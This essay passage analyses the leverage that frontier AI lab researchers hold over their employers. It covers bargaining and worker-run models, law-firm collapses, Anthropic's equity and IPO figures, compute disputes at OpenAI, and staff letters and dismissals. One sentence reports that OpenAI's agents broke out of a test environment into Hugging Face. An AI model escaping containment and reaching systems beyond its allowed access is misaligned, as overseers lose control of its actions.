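Suppose a lab and its team are worth 100 together, but apart the lab is worth 20 and the team 60. They gain 20 by staying together. If they split this gain equally, the lab gets 30 and the team gets 70. The owners get less than a third of the value, even though they hold all the legal control.

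Now suppose that no sponsor will supply compute, and the team alone is worth only 10. The two sides would be worth a total of 30 apart, so staying together gains them 70. An equal split of that gain leaves the lab with 55 and the team with 45. The researchers are as talented as before, but their share has fallen by 25 because they can't get compute elsewhere. The compute supplier therefore determines much of the staff's leverage, even if no one ever leaves.

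| Case | Lab alone | Team alone | Gain from staying together | Lab gets | Team gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sponsor supplies compute | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| No sponsor | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| The sponsor keeps 20 of the 60 for itself | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A sponsor supplies compute, but the lab can hire a partial replacement team | 35 | 60 | 5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

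The third case is more realistic than the first, since a sponsor will want a return. Its terms depend on competition. If several companies with spare compute want the same researchers, they will have to offer them most of what a single sponsor could have kept.

The fourth case shows how a lab's cash can strengthen its owners' position. Every 10 in value that the owners could rebuild without the team adds 5 to their share, as long as the two sides still gain by staying together. If the lab could rebuild to more than 40, lab and team would be worth more apart than together, and a split would be sensible rather than a failure of governance.

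The result depends on the assumption of an equal split. *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?* (De Meza and Lockwood, 1998) considers bargaining in which an outside option matters only if it beats what a person would get anyway. Under that rule, the team gets 50 without a sponsor, because its alternative is worth only 10. With a sponsor it gets 60, just enough to keep it from leaving. The sponsor is then worth 10 to the team instead of 25. A sponsor helps the team under both rules, but under the second, a weak outside option may give staff no leverage.

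Both rules treat the team as a single negotiator. In a team of several hundred, an engineer who threatens to resign alone puts almost none of the 100 at risk, and the lab can usually let that person leave. Staff outweigh owners only if enough of them would leave together, which depends on what each expects the others to do.

### Runs on banks and law firms

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the classic account of how such expectations can destroy a sound institution. A bank lends for years but lets depositors withdraw whenever they like. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1, and the bank could raise only $70 if it had to call in its loans today. The bank can easily pay 20 people who want their money, but if all 100 come, the first 70 get their dollar and the last 30 get nothing.

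A depositor who expects the others to wait should therefore wait too, but one who expects them to run should get to the front of the queue, even if the bank's loans are good. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by acting differently alone. Governments prevent many runs by insuring deposits, which removes the reason to hurry, and a bank can also suspend withdrawals. Neither remedy has an obvious equivalent for employees, as Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) pointed out in *Worker Runs*, and a lab cannot suspend resignations.

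Morley's *Why Law Firms Collapse* reviewed 37 large firms that had collapsed since 1988 and argued that law firms can suffer something very like a bank run. Many of the 37 were still profitable when they closed. Typically, profits slip from an earlier peak, and then a senior partner who brings in a lot of business leaves, sometimes after losing a power struggle. Other partners, associates and clients follow. The firm's rent and debts stay the same, so the remaining partners have less to share, and more of them leave.

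Partners are unusually sensitive to this because they own the firm and live on its profits. The most productive partners also tend to leave first, since they bring in more than they take out. The firm must also return departing partners' capital. Howrey, a firm that later went bankrupt, paid more than $113 million to departed partners in 2010, when its total revenue was $262 million. Partners who stay to the end may have to return some of their recent pay to creditors, which is another reason to leave early.

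At the 16 of the 37 firms with data on partners' moves, departures rose steeply towards the end. On average, a firm lost about 11% of its partners in its last six months and almost 16% in its last year. These figures are probably too low, because the database records a move only when the partner appears at a new firm. Similar firms that stayed healthy had no such rise. The pattern fits a run, but it would also appear if partners were responding separately to the same bad news.

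Dewey & LeBoeuf, once among the 20 largest US law firms, collapsed in about four months. Its chairman had told partners in October 2011 that about a third of the firm's roughly 300 partners had guaranteed pay. On 27 January 2012 he told them that about half of the previous year's net income of $250 million was already committed to pensions and overdue pay, according to Insurance Journal's *The Dewey Chronicles* (2012). Groups of partners began leaving within weeks. A team of 12 insurance lawyers went to a competitor, and merger talks with at least two other firms failed.

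More than 160 partners had resigned from the law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf by 11 May 2012, according to the firm's count in Insurance Journal's *Dewey & Leboeuf Files for Chapter 11 in Record U.S. Law Firm Collapse* (2012). The firm filed for bankruptcy on 28 May with about $13 million in cash and $255 million in unpaid bills to collect. It owed $225 million to secured lenders and $90 million to other creditors, according to ABA Journal's *Dewey Files for Bankruptcy, Lists More than $300M in Debt*.

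Dewey's guarantees show the risk of promising fixed pay to prevent a run. A guarantee stops a person worrying about colleagues leaving only if the money is certain to be there. Dewey promised more than it could comfortably pay, so the guarantees left less for everyone else. According to Morley, many of the guarantees went to existing partners who had threatened to leave, and one leading partner's pay rose from $5 million to $8 million a year.

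### When leaving becomes the better choice

In a mass exit, each departure weakens the remaining employees' reason to stay, which leads more of them to leave. For example, suppose each employee of a lab expects to earn $1 million in salary by staying, plus shares that will be worth $4 million if everyone stays and nothing if everyone leaves. If *x* is the fraction of staff expected to leave, staying pays 1 + 4(1 − *x*), in millions of dollars.

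| Share expected to leave | Staying pays ($ million) | With an outside offer of 3 | With an outside offer of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 25% | 4 | Stay | Stay |
| 50% | 3 | Indifferent | Stay |
| 75% | 2 | Leave | Stay |
| 87.5% | 1.5 | Leave | Indifferent |
| 100% | 1 | Leave | Leave |

An employee with an outside offer worth $3 million should leave once *x* passes 50%. If the offer is worth $1.5 million, the threshold is 87.5%. A better offer can make the lab more fragile even if it is worth less than what the lab pays in good times, because people need to expect fewer departures before they leave too.

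Everyone in this example would prefer to stay if the others stayed, because $5 million is more than either offer. But if they all expect a mass exit, they will all leave, and each will be at least $2 million worse off than if they had all stayed. Staff would accept an offer above $5 million whatever their colleagues did, and the lab would then have lost them to a better employer.

Real employees have different offers, which can make the size of an exit very hard to predict. Suppose a tenth of the staff have offers of $5.2 million and resign at once. Staying now pays $4.6 million. If another fifth have offers of $4.7 million, they leave too, and staying pays $3.8 million. The next 30% then leave for offers of $4 million, after which the remaining 40% accept offers of $3 million and the lab has no staff left. If the second group's offers had been worth $4.5 million instead of $4.7 million,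 the lab would have lost only the first tenth.

Hoffmann and Vladimirov built a more general version in which staff learn privately how well the firm is doing and then choose whether to stay. A run is possible whenever staying is better than the outside option if everyone else stays, but worse if everyone else leaves. They cite the example of Credit Suisse in 2021, where many bankers left after heavy losses, including many who had played no part in them. They also cite a study of more than 10 million workers, which found that a first resignation in a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of further resignations in that team. The effect is modest, a bad manager could produce it without one resignation causing another, and most departures at most companies evidently don't start a run.

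### Letters and open job offers

Before a mass departure can begin, employees need some idea of what their colleagues will do. A researcher who is angry about a dismissal may guess that friends are too, but not know whether the several hundred other employees would resign. When staff sign a public letter, each signatory can see the other names and knows that the other signatories can see them too. A confidential staff survey might collect the same opinions, but only the managers who read it would learn the results.

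Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed the letter. An employee who took every signature literally would expect 97% of the staff to leave. Under the invented payoffs, staying would then pay about $1.1 million, so even an offer of $1.5 million would be better. An employee who thought only half the signatories meant it would expect 48% to leave. Staying would then pay just over $3 million, so that person would narrowly turn down an offer of $3 million. The letter's effect therefore depended heavily on how many signatures people believed, and Microsoft's offer of jobs to everyone mattered so much because it made the signatures more believable.

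A job offer open to all staff gives an alternative to people who have none, including those who would struggle to find one quickly. It also shows every employee that all their colleagues have an alternative. In the table above, raising the offer from $1.5 million to $3 million lowers the threshold from 87.5% to 50%.

The new job may also become more attractive as more people accept it, because researchers want to work with their old colleagues. Suppose the job is worth $1.5 million to someone who goes alone, rising steadily to $4 million if the whole staff moves. The threshold then falls from 87.5% to about 54%, although a lone leaver gets no more than before. Something similar happened in 2014, when most of the remaining partners at Bingham McCutchen, a failing law firm, moved together to a competitor, Morgan Lewis.

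An employer that can hire a whole team therefore strengthens the staff's position by raising what they could earn elsewhere, as in the bargaining example, and by making it more credible that they would leave together. To have either effect on a frontier lab's staff, the employer needs enough compute.

Public commitments can also persuade people to stay. In 2014 the chairman of the law firm Patton Boggs asked each remaining partner to commit to staying, and about 90% agreed. The promises were unwritten and legally unenforceable, but most of the partners stayed long enough to complete a merger, and Morley thinks the request may have saved the firm. Like the OpenAI letter, the promises changed what people expected their colleagues to do, but toward staying rather than leaving.

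### How well the models fit a lab

Investors own a lab's shares, as they do at most companies, and on Morley's theory this should make the lab sturdier than a law firm. He compares partner-owned law firms with Slater and Gordon, a firm operating in Australia and Britain that had sold shares to the public. In 2015 it had $741 million of debt it couldn't repay. For two years it defaulted on its loans but went on paying its lawyers, and then its creditors took over 95% of the equity and the firm survived. Morley admits that one case is not a controlled experiment, and in the published version he claims only that partner ownership explains law firms' fragility "in part".

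But frontier researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, so they are more exposed to their employer's decline than Slater and Gordon's lawyers were. Morley treats this exposure as a matter of degree. An associate who gets a fifth of her pay in profit-based bonuses has less reason to run than a partner who is paid entirely from profits. A researcher with four-fifths of her expected pay in shares, as in the threshold model, is closer to the partner. Saatchi & Saatchi had outside shareholders, as Slater and Gordon did, but its key executives still left together.

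A departing US law partner is entitled to her capital back, though the firm may spread the payments over several years, whereas a departing lab employee normally forfeits unvested shares. In the threshold model, the forfeited shares are worth $4 million if nobody else is leaving, but only $400,000 if 90% are expected to leave. Unvested shares therefore deter the first resignation but do little to stop a run of departures once it has started.

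Hoffmann and Vladimirov also find that when a worker leaves and forfeits unvested shares, the stakes of those who stay grow, which favours stability. Suppose a firm has 100 shares outstanding and promises 50 more to each of two workers if they stay. If both stay, each owns 25% of the firm. If one leaves, the other owns 33%, and is worse off only if the firm loses more than a quarter of its value. At a large lab this effect would be small. If employees' unvested shares made up 5% of the total and half the staff forfeited theirs, the stakes of those who remained would rise by less than 3%. Losing half the researchers would surely reduce the lab's value by more than that. In an earlier paper, *Financing Skilled Labor* (2021), Vladimirov found that paying in equity can make departures more contagious, especially when employers compete hard for skilled people. At a large lab, that seems the stronger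 of the two effects.

Replacement hiring weakens both models. Hoffmann and Vladimirov assume that a firm can't replace leavers with equally productive people. If a lab could instead replace half of them in time to protect its shares, staying would pay 5 − 2*x*, which never falls below $3 million, and an outside offer of $3 million could not start a run. A lab with as much cash as Anthropic can afford to hire on this scale. Law firms usually cannot, because they don't build up cash reserves, as Morley explained in an interview for TalksOnLaw's *Why Law Firms Implode*. But hiring senior researchers takes months, while a public letter can collect hundreds of signatures in a day, so money helps in a crisis mainly if the staff already believe that the lab will use it well.

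A lab also loses customers more slowly than a law firm when staff leave. A law firm's clients often follow a departing partner immediately, but a lab can keep selling its current model for a few months after the people who trained it have left.

The threshold model describes actual departures, like those of Dewey's partners. The OpenAI letter was only a conditional threat, which the bargaining model describes better because an outside option can change a deal even if no one uses it. The threshold model is still needed to explain why the board could believe that people who had never had to act together would leave together.

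Neither model deals well with loyalty or belief in a mission. Morley gives friendship and trust an important place because law firms have so few financial ties to hold partners together. At a lab, people may stay out of loyalty to colleagues or leave out of loyalty to a dismissed founder, and someone who believes the new leaders are dangerous might accept a large pay cut to leave. Adding a monetary value for each of these motives would not help if the value could be any size, because the model would then fit every possible outcome without explaining why it happened.

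Growth makes loyalty even harder to judge. Each departure does less damage to a larger firm, but the personal ties that keep people from leaving are also weaker, and Morley considers the overall effect of size ambiguous. OpenAI has nearly six times as many employees as it had in 2023, so it could now lose 100 people more easily, but it may also have many more employees who feel no particular attachment to one another.

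Some observations would count clearly against the bargaining model. If researchers with no access to compute regularly won the same concessions as those with a rich sponsor, the sponsor could not be the source of their leverage. If a lab lost most of its senior researchers and still trained a leading model on schedule, the owners' 20 would be far too low.

If departures after a crisis came at a steady rate instead of speeding up as colleagues left, that would be evidence against the threshold model. If employees paid mostly in cash left just as quickly as similar colleagues paid mostly in shares, falling share values could not be causing the departures. The strongest evidence against Morley's explanation would be several partner-owned law firms surviving long insolvencies, or investor-owned firms collapsing as suddenly as Dewey did even though they kept paying good salaries.

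## What keeps researchers in place, and what they can demand

A lab cannot forbid its researchers to resign, so it has to make staying more attractive than leaving. It can offer money, a purpose they believe in, colleagues they like working with and more computing time than almost any other employer could. Researchers who are hard to replace can use the threat of leaving to influence the lab's policies.

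### Pay and unvested shares

Salary is the weakest tie because a rich rival can quickly match it. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a fairly senior grade. By November the range was $350,000 to $850,000, according to *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* (The Free Press Journal). The two ranges may cover different jobs, so they are a poor measure of how fast pay rose. A few elite researchers get far more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for recruits in 2025 pushed their total packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

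Unvested shares are a stronger tie, because a person who resigns normally forfeits them. US technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. But Curi reports that top researchers get favourable vesting schedules, which presumably means they wait less. If so, the tie is weaker for the people a lab most wants to keep.

Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of what its staff would lose by leaving. Many of them hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, these options carried paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The holders had to keep working at Anthropic to get the other $46 billion.

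Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive as the units vest. At the end of June it had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for these units, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The two figures total about $70 billion, an average of $13 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. However, they come from different dates and use different valuation methods, and individual holdings vary widely.

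A rival that hired half the staff and replaced what they forfeited would therefore need about $35 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2023. Few companies could pay that at short notice, but hiring the thirty people who matter most to the next training run would cost far less.

### How many people leave

The best published retention figures covering several labs come from SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers across the technology industry. In May 2025 it reported how many of each company's hires from between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The last column below converts each figure into a yearly rate, assuming people left at a steady pace.

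| Company | Still employed after two years | Implied departures per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These rates suggest that OpenAI, which lost about a third of these recruits within two years, has long had to replace people faster than Anthropic. None of the rates is high enough to suggest that a company is about to fall apart.

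SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. If SignalFire didn't adjust for company size, part of the gap is because Anthropic was the smallest of the three and had fewer people to lose.

The figures also describe people hired before the recruiting contest of 2025. They cover all employees, so they don't measure how often senior researchers leave. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its September 2026 workforce arrived later. SignalFire's 80% describes a small group who joined when the company was much smaller.

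More recent evidence is anecdotal. Andrew Benson runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies. He told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic before its listing because they knew how much leaving would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. If he is right, some of that loyalty depended on a rising share price.

### When the shares become money

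Shares in a private company can keep employees from leaving even after the shares vest. An employee with 100,000 vested options at an exercise price of $2.91, the average at Anthropic, would have a gain of about $8 million at the offer price of $83 a share. At many private companies, she would have only a few months after resigning to exercise the options. If she paid tax at 45%, she could owe $3.6 million on shares she had no way to sell. Many people in that position stay until the company lists or arranges a sale.

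Anthropic let staff sell shares before its listing. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it completed a tender offer for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, worth $4.66 billion. Anyone who sold $1 million of shares in April gave up shares worth $3.2 million at the November offer price. The sales let staff buy a house while keeping most of their wealth in the company, but management decided when the sales happened and who could take part. OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak, so its employees will depend on such sales for longer.

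After a listing, a lock-up usually stops employees from selling shares for three to six months. Anthropic chose a gradual version, in which staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. The employee with 100,000 options can then sell just enough to cover her tax.

A lock-up protects the share price but does little to keep employees from leaving. Anthropic's restrictions apply to former employees as well as current ones, so employees gain nothing by staying until the restrictions end. Vesting does give them a reason to stay, but that incentive was already weakening before the listing. About half of the gains on Anthropic's options had vested by the end of June, and 61% by the end of September. Unvested gains fell from $48 billion to $46 billion in those three months,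 although total gains grew by a fifth.

Wealth also makes the remaining shares matter less. Another $4 million would quintuple the wealth of a person with $1 million but add only 4% to the wealth of a person with $100 million. The second person can afford to retire, start a company or resign over a principle. In the threshold model, such a person does not need an outside offer in order to leave.

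The number of people in this position is uncertain. Hill estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million of shares after the listing, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports an earlier Hill estimate of only about 50. The prospectus doesn't disclose individual holdings, so nobody outside the company can say which estimate is closer. Sacra, another research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested shares.

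Benson points out that joining early did more for employees' wealth than seniority, since someone who took a junior job in 2023 may now be richer than a senior recruit of 2026. The staff who remember furthest back into how Anthropic built its models therefore tend to have the weakest financial reason to stay. Recent recruits have more unvested shares relative to their wealth, but they received them at much higher prices and could lose interest in staying if the price fell.

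Large holdings give employees a reason to want the company to do well. An employee with $50 million in shares that she cannot yet sell would be foolish to start a mass exit. Once one had begun, though, her shares would do little to keep her at the company, and the same is true of unvested shares.

### Mission and colleagues

Fore, citing Axios, reports that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about whether Anthropic can keep employees who are committed to its mission when so much money is involved. The company's interviewers have begun to ask candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had "said no, I would not be happy".

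The question probably screens out some people who care only about money. But candidates can easily prepare for it, and Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews. Turning down a large offer is better evidence that someone cares about more than money. When Meta was offering enormous packages in 2025, Amodei declined to match them and said that several of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". TechRepublic reported that at least two engineers did move to Meta. Amodei had an obvious interest in describing his staff as loyal, but the small number of reported departures is consistent with his account.

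Anthropic has also reserved about 934 million shares to match employees' charitable donations, Financial Express reports. At the offer price, they would be worth about $78 billion. An employee who plans to give away most of their fortune might value the match more than a raise.

However, loyalty to a mission is different from loyalty to an employer. A researcher who cares most about safety will stay while the lab seems the best place to work on it, but may leave as soon as another looks better. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly for this reason.

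Ties between colleagues can weaken a lab's hold on its researchers in the same way. The 2023 paper that introduced Meta's Llama model had 14 authors, and only three of them still worked at Meta by mid-2025. Whatever made the first few leave, most of the team had already gone by the time the last few left.

### Compute inside the lab

A lab's compute gives researchers a reason to stay only if the lab supports their projects, because managers who give compute to one team have to deny it to another.

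OpenAI lost staff over access to computing power in early 2026. Its researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits". The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report citing ten current and former employees, found that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or got too few to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected, and one former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen".

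The clearest case is Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it has already learned. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly doubted Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. Tworek left in January after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI".

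Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His reply does not directly contradict the complaints, because the company could be spending heavily on foundational research, mostly on language models, while refusing nearly everyone who works on anything else.

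The same report links two other departures to OpenAI's change of strategy, but neither was mainly about compute. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on model policy, joined Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said she had been given the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

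Tworek's case shows why it is hard for a lab to keep a researcher who is dissatisfied with his share of compute. Pachocki could have satisfied Tworek only by taking chips from projects that Pachocki considered better, at a time when OpenAI was under pressure from Google and Anthropic. Because chips were scarce, refusing him was defensible, even though OpenAI lost a senior researcher as a result.

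### What the law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where it is unusually hard to stop people from moving to a rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost every agreement that bars a person from working for a competitor after leaving. The rule dates from 1872, and amendments that took effect in 2024 extended it to agreements signed outside California and let employees sue over attempts to enforce them. California's courts also reject the theory of inevitable disclosure, which some other states use to let an employer block a move because the person could hardly avoid using the employer's secrets in the new job.

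Trade-secret law still applies, but a lab needs evidence that someone took or used its secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired several xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had said too little about what OpenAI itself had done wrong, but she let xAI amend its complaint. Suits like these may make departing employees and the companies that hire them more careful with confidential material.

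British law gives employers more power. English courts will enforce a ban on joining a competitor if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such terms to stop some UK staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for as long as a year, while still paying them. Google said it used the terms selectively.

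Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so six months is a long time to be away from the field. A researcher who spends a year at home before joining a rival returns with partly outdated knowledge, which makes them less valuable to the rival and less eager to resign. But if half of a British lab's researchers walked out, the lab would still lose them at once, and their next employer would only have to wait.

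Some of the reported limits in China concern travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that the parent company of the AI lab DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These measures make it harder to join a foreign lab, but they don't stop a researcher from moving to a competitor in the same city. Chinese law does allow non-compete agreements of up to two years.

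In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company withdrew the terms and released most former employees from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The threat to his shares was meant to prevent bad publicity but helped to create it. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and let staff raise concerns about risk in public.

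### What Anthropic tells investors about losing people

Anthropic lists failure to retain key staff among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning proves little by itself, since nearly every company that sells shares to the public includes one like it. More specifically, Anthropic says that competition for qualified employees is exceptionally intense and has escalated significantly. It also expects its rapid growth to keep straining its management.

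Anthropic attributes its efficiency partly to its "high talent density". It took in more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, so it could afford to pay a great deal to keep someone important, even after its compute bills. Revenue per employee doesn't measure what the company would lose if one person left, because a researcher who fixes a failing training run may matter more to future revenue than hundreds of colleagues.

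Losing founders could also change who governs Anthropic. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders' special share will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Once enough of them have left, control would pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. A quarrel among the founders could therefore lead to the loss of some of Anthropic's best-known people and shift control to the trustees.

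Staff can also do harm without resigning. Anthropic warned that outsiders might pressure employees to hand over sensitive data, CBS News reports. Tighter internal security would reduce this risk, but it might make the lab a less pleasant place to do research.

### Leverage without leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying and trying to change it. He argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. The most sought-after researchers at a frontier lab can nearly always leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to retain top research talent.

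In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US government over military uses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was a competitor of their employers, which wanted the government as a customer. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

More than 1,000 people signed the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition on the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ nearly 10,000 people, and Google's staff signed letters of this kind too, so perhaps a tenth of the eligible staff signed, or fewer. In the 2023 crisis, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign. Managers have much less reason to give way to a petition that makes no such threat and comes from a minority spread over several companies.

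Anthropic has unconditionally accepted only the less demanding part of the idea. According to Mowshowitz, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so the usual financial incentive to stay had not kept him. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then publicly endorsed his concerns, and one put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

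Those endorsements carried less risk than they would have at most companies. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the prospectus acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". Anthropic could not easily discipline an employee for repeating its chief executive's own estimate. The episode shows that Anthropic tolerates public dissent about the danger of AI, but it is weaker evidence that dissent changes what the company does.

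OpenAI offers better evidence of researchers' influence. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, after some researchers openly criticised it. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill in California on independent auditing. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation.

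An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". This is plausible, because in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company could reasonably want more outside auditing after that, whatever its staff thought. People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and preferred to shape it.

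All three explanations could apply to the two bills, and timing can't separate them because the incidents, the staff pressure and the political backlash came within months of one another. Researchers are also often the first to see the technical evidence and the ones who explain it to executives. Brockman's donation is a better test, because growing capabilities are a poor reason to stop funding a political group, while criticism from researchers OpenAI needed is an obvious one. But public embarrassment might have been enough even if nobody had been likely to resign.

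### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. A week earlier David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, had resigned and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in an article in The Atlantic.

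The three researchers published a letter about their dismissal on or shortly before 9 October. They denied being the source of a recent article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, and argued that such abrupt dismissals could make remaining staff afraid to raise safety concerns. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

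OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated three quieter employees the same way. A lab needs rules about confidential material, particularly if its models are dangerous in the wrong hands. But the dismissals can discourage dissent even if they were justified, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what is allowed.

The dismissals also suggest that a researcher's leverage depends on their job. All three worked on safety, and a lab can usually go on training its next model after dismissing a few safety researchers. It would hesitate much longer before dismissing three people who run its largest training jobs. The employees best placed to notice a danger may therefore be easier for a lab to lose than many others, unless more powerful colleagues take their side.

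### A check on executives, or a reason to distrust a lab's promises

One view is that scarce researchers restrain executives, which hardly anyone else can do. These researchers understand the technology, learn of problems before regulators do, and cannot be replaced quickly. On this view, Brockman's reversal and the letters over military contracts were healthy, because a chief executive who must persuade expert staff is less likely to act recklessly.

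The record gives this view only limited support, because scarcity does not make researchers cautious. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same leverage to defeat a board that the founders had set up to be independent of investors, and to restore the chief executive it had dismissed. Researchers might also use their leverage to demand more compute for a dangerous project. Many of them now hold shares worth millions, so they have a financial interest in faster growth.

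The other view is that a small, unelected group can make a company go back on its word. Policymakers in Washington have complained to Curi's sources that AI companies sometimes oppose regulation and sometimes support it. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer leading on policy. That source had a stake in the matter, since the administration opposed much of the regulation the researchers wanted. A White House official, however, told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner. Executives can also change their minds without pressure from staff.

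This second view is right about promises that staff oppose. If a chief executive agrees to supply a military system that the lab's best engineers refuse to build, the customer may get it late or not at all. But staff pressure makes other promises more reliable. An executive who has publicly accepted outside evaluators, with the support of hundreds of researchers, would find it hard to send them away. A government or business partner therefore has good reason to find out what a lab's senior researchers think of an agreement before relying on the chief executive's signature.

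## Compute: who owns the machines and what the contracts allow

An independent lab rents most of its machines, usually for years at a time. The contracts affect how long the lab could survive a mass exit of staff, and whether the people who left could build anything comparable.

### How a lab gets its machines

The simplest way for a lab to get compute is to rent it from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company buys the chips, arranges the electricity and repairs whatever breaks, and the lab pays for computing time. A frontier lab needs so much that it usually has to reserve capacity long in advance. Anthropic attributes the recent rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

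A lab that has reserved too little compute can buy more at short notice, but at a higher price. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this was a main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

A lab can also lease the chips themselves. Anthropic has signed five-year leases with Broadcom for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. A lease gives the lab particular machines for a fixed period, whereas a cloud contract usually gives it an amount of computing service.

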